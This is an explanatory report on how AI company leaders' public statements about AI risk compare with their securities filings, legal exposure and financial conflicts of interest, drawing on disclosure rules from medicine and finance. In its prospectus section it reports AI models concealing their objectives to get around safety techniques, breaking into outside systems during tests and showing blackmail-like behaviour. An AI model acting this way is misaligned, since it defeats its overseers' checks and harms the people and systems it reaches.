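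The developers also talked mostly about dangers other than those in the public argument. Eleven of the 13 (85 percent) named discrimination, and two (15 percent) named misalignment, in which an AI system acts against what people intend. None of the largest 100 companies named the race between developers or the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI. Meta was among them, although Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that something close to concentration of power was his main worry. The distraction account would predict the opposite order, with companies emphasizing distant catastrophe over present harms. Companies probably mention discrimination first because it is already illegal and people already sue over it.

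Saeri and colleagues compared these acknowledgements with 272 experts' judgements of how severe each risk would probably be by 2030. The rank correlation was -0.16 (95 percent interval -0.54 to 0.28), where 1 would mean that companies most often named the risks experts rated most severe, and -1 would mean the reverse. The researchers call the two uncorrelated, but with only 23 risks to compare, the data are about as consistent with a fairly strong tendency to avoid naming severe risks as with no tendency.

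A bigger limitation for this report is that the sample included only companies already listed in December 2025, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. The study therefore covers the part of the industry whose leaders have mostly been calm about risk.

Some companies also report privately to regulators. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, and the European Union requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Comparing leaders' speeches with these reports would be a better test than comparing them with 10-Ks, because the reports aren't written for investors. California keeps its reports confidential, so outsiders can't make that comparison there.

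### Whether investors price the danger

A chief executive who wants a high share price should care which warnings move it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied this using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the articles by type of AI risk and measured how strongly each American share's price moved with surprises in each type of news. Shen then tested whether the most exposed shares earned more than the least exposed, which would mean that investors demanded higher returns for carrying that risk.

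Shares most exposed to news about misinformation earned between 0.49 and 0.57 percentage points a month more than the least exposed, after standard adjustments. News about the other three types of risk (privacy and security, misuse, and economic and environmental harm) showed no reliable effect. The misinformation result may have little to do with false information, because the peaks in that news came mostly from government action, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen suggests that investors were reacting to uncertainty about policy.

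Shen did not test the category closest to loss of control, which covers failures of AI systems themselves, because it produced no usable news measure. A test might find nothing anyway, since a disaster that wiped out every company would give investors no reason to prefer one share to another. If investors price regulation instead, a chief executive has more to lose with them by promising to support a strict law than by giving a probability of extinction.

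### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's essays

Two days before Amodei's September essay, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would word "a doozy of a risk factor". The State of AI, a news site, argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that this would change once its officers and directors had to sign a statement of the risks.

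The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Facebook's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But length is weak evidence of how worried a company is. The second-longest risk section in Mills's chart, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology that hardly anyone expects to cause a global catastrophe.

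The carefully worded passage about "catastrophic or existential risks" concerns advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that people hold this concern even "within our organization", a phrase Nolan quotes. Hubinger, one of those people, had been blunter in a September post quoted by The State of AI: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Mowshowitz complained that existential risk appears only in the passive voice, as if nobody in particular would be causing it.

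The table compares the prospectus with Amodei's two essays on subjects that both cover.

| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" | Much faster since the summer; companies must slow down |
| AI that builds AI | The core of the business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it | Companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all" |
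| Agents acting alone | Could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| New regulation | Could follow an accident and hurt the business | Necessary |

On most of these subjects, the essays and the prospectus describe the same risks. The essays include dates, amounts of money and demands for action, while the prospectus lists possibilities, each of which "could adversely affect our business". They differ partly because a prospectus is meant to describe risks to an investment, not how Anthropic would address risks to the world.

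In some places Anthropic was more specific with investors than that suggests. It told them that its models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It said that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. After the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, a company that described incidents like these as hypothetical would risk a lawsuit. The plain descriptions are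 therefore weak evidence of unusual candour, though they are still useful as a record of what happened.

The statements conflict most over AI that builds better AI. In a September essay, Amodei wrote that this process could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Six weeks later, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus told investors that the company expected to lose to its rivals unless it achieved this. Both statements can be honest, because a company may think that it has to automate its research as long as everyone else is free to, and that governments should stop everyone. Still, readers would expect Anthropic to race if they saw only the prospectus and to hold back if they saw only the essay.

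The comparison counts against the product-promotion account, because the people about to buy $81 billion of shares were given a less dramatic version of the risk than the one anyone could read free online. It also counts against the legal incentives, which predict that the filing would be gloomier than the public statements. Mowshowitz's explanation is that Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That would be a small example of the reassurance account applying to the company that warns most.

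Timing complicates this a little, because US law limits what a company may say to promote its shares around a sale. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, it gave no price or number of shares and said the notice was not an offer. SEC rules generally let a company discuss other subjects until 30 days before it files publicly. The September essay appeared 44 days before the public filing. If Amodei said less in October, legal advice would be enough to explain it.

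After the sale, his tone was somewhat softer. In the November essay he wrote that people can never reduce the risks to zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small" (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He also rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, which does not fit easily with his own estimate of about 25 percent at the start of the year. The prospectus also describes the danger as depending on how carefully people build AI. But Amodei presents this as a view he reached before Anthropic existed, and the same essay asks for a strict law, so it would be a mistake to read much into one change of emphasis.

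In that essay, he announced a delay to Anthropic's next models. If the company had decided on the delay before the sale and left it out of the prospectus, buyers could argue that it had omitted a material fact. But they would have had no loss to claim for in early December, because the shares were well above the offer price.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also differs from the usual filing in describing the company, on its cover, as a public benefit corporation. Such a company has to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Because Anthropic sold shares on that description, investors have grounds to complain if it turns out to be careless, whereas an ordinary software company has made them no such promise.

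### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia

Among the older companies, Meta shows the clearest contrast between what it told the public and what it told investors. Zuckerberg's public letter of July 2024 promised that open models would be safer. In its annual report for that year, Meta told investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties did with AI technologies, and that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". The statements differ in emphasis but are compatible, because openness could make models safer on average even if Meta can't control any single user.

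Microsoft has warned shareholders about AI since 2018, when it wrote that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that biased data could lead to legal liability and damage its reputation. Nadella did not contradict this warning when he said five years later that he was not at all worried about AGI, because he was talking about superintelligence and the warning was about faulty products.

Nvidia has told investors in recent annual reports that AI might have "unintended consequences", and that governments' concern about misuse has led to restrictions on its chips. The 1995 law encourages every listed company to describe its worries in filings while its executives speak confidently in public, so the contrast with Huang's microwave comparison and his estimate of zero is weak evidence of hypocrisy. Nvidia's warnings are also mostly about how other people's fear of AI could hurt its sales, and Huang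 would probably agree with them.

At Alphabet, as at Anthropic, the public statements have been more alarming than the filing. Pichai has spoken of humanity losing control of AI, and Hassabis signed the extinction statement. Alphabet warned investors, in wording it introduced in its report for 2018, that AI products can raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that threaten everyone equally, which is a reasonable defense for leaving out human extinction, but a weaker one for a company that is building the technology.

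Huang and Hassabis disagree sharply about AI, yet Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing about dangerous capabilities in either man's company's annual report. Lawyers facing the same rules write similar documents whatever the chief executive believes, so 10-Ks are a poor guide to belief. Anthropic's prospectus is the exception. Its founders believe in the danger, and the law punishes omissions more severely in an S-1 than in a 10-K; either or both could explain the difference. The prospectus OpenAI is expected to file would help separate these explanations, because the same law would apply but Altman has warned about the danger only at times.

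### The legal price of speaking

Regulators have punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, which the SEC calls "AI-washing", usually with small penalties. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering systems to restaurants, with making misleading statements about how much its product did without human help, but did not fine it. That April, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million on claims of automation when people were completing the purchases by hand. These cases are small compared with the $8.2 billion in penalties and repayments the SEC obtained in its 2024 financial year.

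All of these cases concerned companies that claimed abilities their products lacked, and none involved exaggerating a product's dangers. A company that wants people to think its model is very powerful therefore takes less legal risk by calling it a threat to humanity than by claiming it can do a particular job. This gives the product-promotion account a mechanism it usually lacks, but nobody has produced evidence that any executive reasoned this way.

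Public warnings about AI became legally riskier on November 12, 2026, when Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The suit, filed a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, asks the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

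A court will usually let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and a public warning makes it hard for the company to argue that it didn't know about the risk. One obstacle is that private plaintiffs under California's unfair-competition law have to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Meta and Google are also defendants in the case, although Zuckerberg and Pichai have mostly been reassuring, so a company can be sued even if its chief executive plays down the risk. But if the judge gives weight to the quotations, lawyers at every laboratory will advise their leaders to say less, and the leaders' silence will be even harder to interpret than it is now.

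Reassurance seems safer for the moment. The Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about a prospectus, that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong, so Huang's estimate of zero would be hard to challenge if he believes it. The tobacco companies lost that kind of protection because their own files showed that they knew better, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had defrauded the public for decades. A similar case against an AI company would need proof that its leaders were privately frightened while they appeared calm in public. Coxon says that many executives are, and a court could order the companies to hand over their messages.

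## Disclosing conflicts of interest: the rules elsewhere and the practice in AI

Leaks and lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' private files about forty years after the industry began disputing the harm from smoking. People who listen to AI executives can't wait that long to learn what the executives privately think, but they could at least learn what the executives stand to gain. Several older fields require speakers to disclose this.

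A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias what a speaker says. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) describes it as a secondary interest, such as money, that may influence judgement about a primary one, such as patients' welfare. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* explains that a declared interest isn't proof of bias, and that readers need the facts to decide for themselves. Having to disclose a conflict may also discourage people from taking it on.

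### Medicine, finance and Congress

Authors who submit to journals that follow the committee's rules must declare jobs, consulting work, shares and options, fees, patents and paid expert testimony on a form they send to the journal. They must declare all support for the work itself, however long ago they received it, and other ties from the past 36 months, according to the instructions in ACNR's *Author Disclosure*. The editors also count rivalries and intellectual beliefs as possible conflicts. Deliberately leaving something out is misconduct, and a journal may correct or retract the article. On an older version of the form, authors had to decide which of their ties might look like a conflict. *A Disclosure Form for Work Submitted to Medical Journals* (2020) proposed that they list the ties and let readers judge whether these are conflicts.

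Anyone can check doctors' declarations against Open Payments, an American register. Drug and medical device makers must report what they pay doctors, and any stakes that doctors or their immediate families own in them, and the government publishes the data on a searchable website. According to HIPAA Journal, the 2025 penalties are $1,406 to $14,067 for failing to report and up to $140,674 for knowingly failing to, with a yearly cap of about $1.4 million. But the health department's inspector general typically issues only three to six penalties a year.

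Financial analysts have the strictest rules. FINRA, the brokers' regulator that Hassabis wants to copy for AI, covers analysts at brokerage firms. Under FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, analysts who write about a company must disclose any stake that anyone in their household has in it, whether their firm owns 1 percent or more of its shares, and whether the company has recently paid them or their firm. The report's front page must include these disclosures or refer readers to them. Analysts have similar duties when they speak to 15 or more people or give media interviews. FINRA can fine or suspend those who break its rules, and Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2241* lists a $2.5 million fine for Deutsche Bank over disclosure and supervision failures. FINRA also bars firms from tying an analyst's pay to particular investment-banking deals, and generally bars analysts from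 trading against their own recommendations.

The duty is simpler for people a company pays to promote its securities. A 1933 law requires them to disclose the payment and its amount. In 2022 Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle charges that she had promoted a crypto token on Instagram without disclosing a $250,000 fee. The law doesn't cover people who promote securities they own. So Huang can tell CBS that the chance of the world ending is zero without mentioning his Nvidia shares, though an analyst who recommended the stock there would have to disclose owning any.

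The US House of Representatives' "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to list federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and that they or their organisation received in the past 36 months. In January 2021 the House added a question about whether a witness is a fiduciary (such as a director, officer or adviser) of any organisation with an interest in the subject, as Responsible Statecraft (2021) reported. Committees publish the answers no later than a day after the witness appears, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

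One version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2021) warns witnesses, just above the signature, that knowingly hiding material information from a House committee is a crime. In practice, witnesses leave things out. The Investigative Reporting Workshop described a 2019 hearing on Chinese influence in Europe at which three of the four witnesses came from think tanks with relevant foreign funding, but only two of the three declared it. A resolution introduced in November 2021 would have barred witnesses who knowingly failed to disclose, but LegiList (2021) shows no sign that the House agreed to it.

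The Senate has no such rule for all its committees. Altman's hearings in 2023 and 2025 and Amodei's in 2023 were in the Senate.

### Whether funding goes with conclusions

The best evidence that these rules address a real problem comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers to compare manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

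Sponsored studies found favourable results for a product's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as independent ones (95 percent interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Favourable overall conclusions were 1.34 times as common in sponsored studies (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. For harms, the estimate was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to tell whether sponsored studies reported favourable results more or less often.

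Companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce some of this difference without any bias. The sponsored studies were no less careful by the usual measures, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). This mismatch is harder to explain by the choice of drug, and it suggests that some of the bias arises when people write up their interpretation of the results.

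*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* looked at 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant link between funding and conclusions. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80 percent) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64 percent). The ratio between those rates, about 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's, so the result is consistent with Cochrane's finding, although the sample was too small to establish a difference of that size.

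The tobacco record is much starker. In a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles about passive smoking, 94 percent of authors with tobacco connections concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with 13 percent of other authors. That made the connected authors about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were "88 times more likely" to, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the contrast when read as ordinary likelihood. Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose their funding.

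In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes how tobacco companies' lawyers helped choose which research to fund, and how the companies set up research organisations that looked independent. In 1988 British tobacco companies recorded a plan to recruit teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive". Companies continued to hide their connections after the lawsuits. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* found that when the UK consulted on plain cigarette packets, tobacco companies cited 35 pieces of evidence from sources connected to them and did not declare the connection for 32.

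Only part of this applies to what AI leaders say about risk. A drug trial has a measurable outcome and can be compared with other trials of the same drug. The risk of human extinction can't be tested in repeated trials, so there's no independent average against which to measure Amodei's or Huang's bias. Both men also run their companies rather than doing outside research for a sponsor, so their essays and interviews are less like sponsored trials than like a drug maker's press releases, for which medicine has no risk ratio.

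It is also much less clear what AI leaders' financial interests would lead them to say about risk. A drug maker wants its drug to work, and a cigarette maker wants smoking to look safe. Bero expects industry groups to minimise harm and public health groups to emphasise it. Huang fits that expectation, but the three laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement don't, and their interests could favour either position. The medical evidence is a good reason to expect money to affect what AI leaders say, but it doesn't show whether money leads them to minimise risk or emphasise it.

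### A jar of coins

Telling people about a conflict of interest may not protect them, even when the direction of the bias is known. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment with 147 people at Carnegie Mellon University, published as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars and earned more for closer guesses. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the estimator read it before guessing.

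The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator guessed accurately and others more when the estimator guessed high, which gave the second group a reason to inflate their suggestions. Half of the estimators advised by the second group learned how their adviser was paid, and their advisers knew in advance that they would.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
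|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between them | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to add another $4.00 to their suggestions. Estimators became more suspicious but subtracted only another $2.67. Advisers earned the most, and estimators the least, when the conflict was disclosed.

The researchers suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Others may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. As for the estimators, people find it very hard to ignore a number they have seen, even when they know it is worthless.

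*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sunita Sah with Loewenstein and Cain, reports another problem with disclosure. People who learned that an adviser would profit if they took the worse of two options trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have looked like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Someone reading a chief executive's essay at home has most of these protections, while a senator questioning the executive in person has fewer.

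Disclosure can also make a speaker more persuasive. Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson (2018) found that people who read a blog post without much thought could trust the writer more after a disclosure, because they took the commercial tie as a sign of expertise. The same effect seems quite likely with AI, because a title like "co-founder of Anthropic" discloses a conflict of interest and is also the reason many people want to hear from the speaker.

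Disclosure does help in some settings. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that people who can refuse a conflict of interest are more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure led advisers to give less biased advice where a strong professional norm put clients first, because it reminded them of the norm. Doctors have such a norm, but AI executives so far have nothing comparable.

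Readers vary in how they respond to disclosures. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and found that the doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary listed industry funding, even if the trial was rigorous. But in a randomised trial with about 1,500 manuscripts, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed peer reviewers at a medical journal the authors' declared conflicts and found that the reviewers' ratings hardly changed.

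The coin experiment was harder on its estimators than the public argument about AI is on its audience in one important way, because each estimator heard from a single adviser and had no other source. Anyone following AI can hear Huang and Amodei contradict each other and can look up what independent researchers think. The experiment was easier in another way, because the estimators could learn exactly which way their adviser had a financial incentive to steer them.

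### What AI leaders have declared

When Altman testified in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. This is probably the best-known declaration of interest by any AI leader. It was accurate about direct holdings, but according to OpenAI's website he had an indirect holding through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small early investment.

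The answer left out his other companies. In June 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* valued his investments at at least $2.8 billion and reported that several of the businesses had dealings with OpenAI. He was a large shareholder in Reddit, for example, which had just agreed to license its content to OpenAI. That September, there were reports that OpenAI might give him shares, but he received none when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus will have to state how many shares he owns and describe any large dealings between OpenAI and businesses in which he has a material interest. Until then, outsiders depend on journalists for much of this information.

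Amodei made his fullest declaration in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. After the company's first day of trading, each 1 percent of Anthropic was worth $17.5 billion, of which a founder who honored the pledge would keep $3.5 billion. That is still enough to influence almost anybody. The pledge also doesn't remove the wish to win, or to decide where tens of billions of dollars in donations go.

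Huang's stake is the easiest to look up because Nvidia, listed since 1999, must report it every year. He owns roughly 3.5 percent of the company, so each trillion dollars of its market value is worth about $35 billion to him. Directors and senior officers of listed companies must also report most trades in their own company's shares within two business days. Amodei has been under the same rules since November. But the reports are in an SEC database, and nobody has to mention them when a leader goes on television.

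AI company leaders usually state their job title when they testify. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) gave his title as co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, then told a House committee that America could win the race to powerful AI and had to get safety right. An attentive listener can infer from such a title that the speaker has a large stake, but not how large it is.

The House disclosure form for witnesses doesn't ask about shares. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, testified about cybersecurity in December 2025. On his *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), he answered "N/A" to the fiduciary question, which may well be correct for an employee who isn't a director or officer. He also reported that Anthropic had no federal contracts related to the subject. The Pentagon had given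 Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million that July, but witnesses only have to list contracts related to the hearing, and they decide which ones are related.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, disclosed a little more than the questions required when he testified for a nonprofit he chairs, the day after Altman's 2023 hearing. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, Schmidt (2023) declared "numerous investments" and named four companies, including SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology. He gave no amounts, and his phrase "including but not limited to" allows for investments he didn't name.

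Disclosure is weakest in open letters. The March 2023 pause letter lists Musk as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter but omits xAI, which he had registered earlier that month. The 2023 extinction statement likewise lists signatories' names and positions but not their financial holdings.

### Research papers

AI research has adopted some of medicine's disclosure rules. Since 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, has required accepted papers to disclose their funding and any competing interests. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* has a similar rule, and *Nature* and *Science* apply their usual rules to AI papers. ICLR, another large conference, mentions conflicts and sponsorship only as possible topics for an optional ethics statement. None of these rules covers company blogs, where laboratories publish most of their safety frameworks and reports on new models,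 or chief executives' personal websites.

Academics also have ties to the companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They examined computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They had to collect this information from CVs and personal web pages because AI has no equivalent of Open Payments.

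The study shows how common company funding is among academics, but not whether it affects their conclusions. A grant for computer vision research may have no effect on what a professor thinks about extinction. A company might also prefer to fund people who already agree with it, which would create a link between funding and opinions without changing anyone's mind. Researchers could test whether such a link exists by coding funded and unfunded academics' statements about risk, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking.

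### Critics, investors, officials and nonprofits

People who dispute what the leaders say have interests too. Andreessen, who admitted no risk in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, runs a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. His firm's posts usually carry a legal notice linking to a list of its investments, which is more than most critics provide, though the list gives no amounts. Authors on both sides also have books to sell. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* both came out in 2025. Royalties are tiny compared with a founder's shares, but a reputation built on one position can be as hard to give up as money.

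Government officials are supposed to meet a stricter standard than witnesses. A criminal law forbids them to work on matters that affect their own finances unless they obtain a waiver. Sacks obtained waivers in 2025, when he was advising the White House on AI. That November, *The New York Times* reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He rejected the paper's account and said he had given up a lot of money to serve. Whether or not his attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" is right, readers should know about those investments when weighing it, just as they should know about Amodei's shares.

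Safety nonprofits are harder to assess because their donors' interests may conflict. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the field through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), also invested in that round and has since moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle. A group with donors like these may need the public to be worried, but may also have more to spend when Anthropic's shares rise. The pledges by Anthropic's founders will tie safety funding more closely to the company's share price if much of the money goes to AI safety.

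The Future of Life Institute's ratings show that financial ties are weak evidence of bias. Anthropic, in which Tallinn invested, got the best grade in the institute's index, as a reader who suspected bias would predict. But xAI got a D even though its founder, Musk, was an early donor to the institute.

Some people in AI have been unusually open about their conflicts of interest. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its public notice gave more detail than most medical journals get. It said that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised the foundation and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety wrote the extinction statement, went further in 2024. A sister organisation of the center had sponsored SB 1047, and critics of the bill pointed out that he had co-founded a company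 that tests AI systems for safety and might gain from it. He said he would give up his shares. Sah and Loewenstein saw the same response to disclosure in the laboratory, though Hendrycks responded this way only after public criticism.

News outlets have begun to declare their own interests as well. *The New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, notes the lawsuit in its articles about the company. Vox tells readers of one of its sections that the section is supported by a foundation whose main funder was an early investor in Anthropic. These notices are a sentence long and appear in the article, where readers will see them.

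### What a usable declaration would contain

A disclosure is useful when it tells an audience something they couldn't guess. Most people would learn nothing new from being told that the chief executive of an AI company owns shares in it, because the job title already suggests a financial interest.

A declaration should include the size of the person's financial interest. A rough band would be enough, such as $1 million to $10 million or more than $1 billion, but it should cover the whole household and include options and shares the person will receive later. The declaration should also cover investments in customers, suppliers and competitors, which Altman's answer left out. It should list any pledge to give money away and note whether the pledge is legally binding.

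Readers of an essay about risk should also know whether the author's company plans to raise money or sell shares in the next few months, as far as securities law allows it to say so, and whether it is lobbying on a bill the essay would help.

The direction of an interest is the hardest item to disclose, because an audience can't tell from "I own shares in Anthropic" whether the owner gains when people are alarmed about AI or when they are calm. A speaker who wants a particular law could state what it would cost their own company and which competitors it would burden more. This would still be the speaker's own estimate, but rivals would be quick to correct any errors.

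*The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which examined industry-funded research on second-hand smoke, recommends that journals require authors to disclose both a sponsor's funding and its role in conducting and writing up the study. For an executive's essay, the equivalent would be disclosing whether lawyers or communications staff edited it.

A declaration by an invented chief executive might read:

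> I run a company that sells AI models to businesses. My family owns about 2 percent of it, worth more than $1 billion, and I also own shares in one of its chip suppliers. I have promised to give most of this away, but the promise isn't binding. We expect to raise money this spring. The law I argue for here would cost us little because we already do most of what it requires. It would cost two of our rivals more. Our lawyers read this essay and removed one paragraph.

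For a nonprofit, the same declaration would name its largest donors and any large holdings those donors have in AI companies. An academic's declaration would list company grants, consulting and computing credits from the past 36 months.

Given Sah's results, a newspaper or a committee clerk should print all this information beside the person's name instead of leaving the speaker to disclose it on stage. The House could do part of this by adding one question about shares to its form, but the Senate would first have to adopt a form.

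## How far to discount what an executive says about risk

Even if an executive declares all their interests, a reader still won't know how far to discount what they say. Executives see unreleased models before almost anyone else, so an audience that ignored them altogether would lose that knowledge. Probability theory offers a way to calculate the discount, but the calculation requires numbers that nobody has measured.

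### Three invented speakers

The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. A statement with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence, because the speaker was equally likely to make it either way.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a particular danger. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100. Suppose also that an executive whose company gains from alarm would warn in 80 percent of the situations where the danger is real and in 60 percent of those where it isn't. That makes 80 justified warnings and 540 unjustified ones. A listener who hears a warning should therefore put the chance of danger at 80/620, or about 13 percent.

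The table adds two other speakers, and all the probabilities in it are made up.

| Statement | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that suits the speaker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | about 13% |
| Warning against the speaker's interest | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | about 53% |
| Reassurance that suits the speaker | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | about 8% |

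A warning that goes against the speaker's interest is strong evidence of danger, because this speaker almost never warns about a danger that doesn't exist. This is true even though the speaker usually stays silent about real dangers.

A self-serving warning is still weak evidence that AI is dangerous. It would be evidence of safety only if the speaker were more likely to warn when AI is safe than when it is dangerous, and even Anthropic's harshest critics don't argue that. People who become calmer because Amodei sounds alarmed are discounting his warning too heavily, since even ignoring it completely would leave their level of worry unchanged.

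Most of the public argument is about the second probability. Amodei's critics and defenders would probably agree that he would warn if the danger were real, but they disagree about whether he would also warn if it weren't. If the first probability is 0.8, a critic who also puts the second at 0.8 should stay at 10 percent after hearing him, while a defender who puts it at 0.2 should move to about 31 percent. Neither can prove the other wrong, because nobody can observe what Amodei would say if AI were safe.

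Conviction raises the second probability just as greed does. Amodei was already arguing about AI strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, and someone with that history would probably still be warning if the danger were small. His consistency is good evidence that he means it, but it makes each new warning less informative. The same goes for LeCun's reassurances. Hinton's alarm in 2023 was more informative because he had worked on neural networks for decades without sounding alarmed. Nadella's move from "not at all worried" to backing deliberate pacing is also somewhat informative, though his conditions happened to suit Microsoft.

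### Why five executives may be one witness

If five executives each independently decided to give a self-serving warning, a listener could multiply the five ratios. The result, 1.33 to the fifth power, is about 4.2, which would raise a belief of 10 percent to about 32 percent.

But suppose all five sell frontier models and would gain from the same law. If the danger is unreal, whatever tempts one of them to warn anyway tempts the others too. In the extreme case, they either all warn or all stay quiet, so warnings after the first add no information, and the listener's belief stays at 13 percent however many of them speak. For the same reason, five calm executives whose companies all sell chips would count as only one source.

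Executives who rely on the same information aren't independent sources. In September 2026 Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown within hours of reading the same essay, and all of them had the attack on Hugging Face in mind. Their agreement was stronger evidence than one endorsement, but much weaker than three independent ones. Hassabis's endorsement probably added the most, because a slowdown suited his company least.

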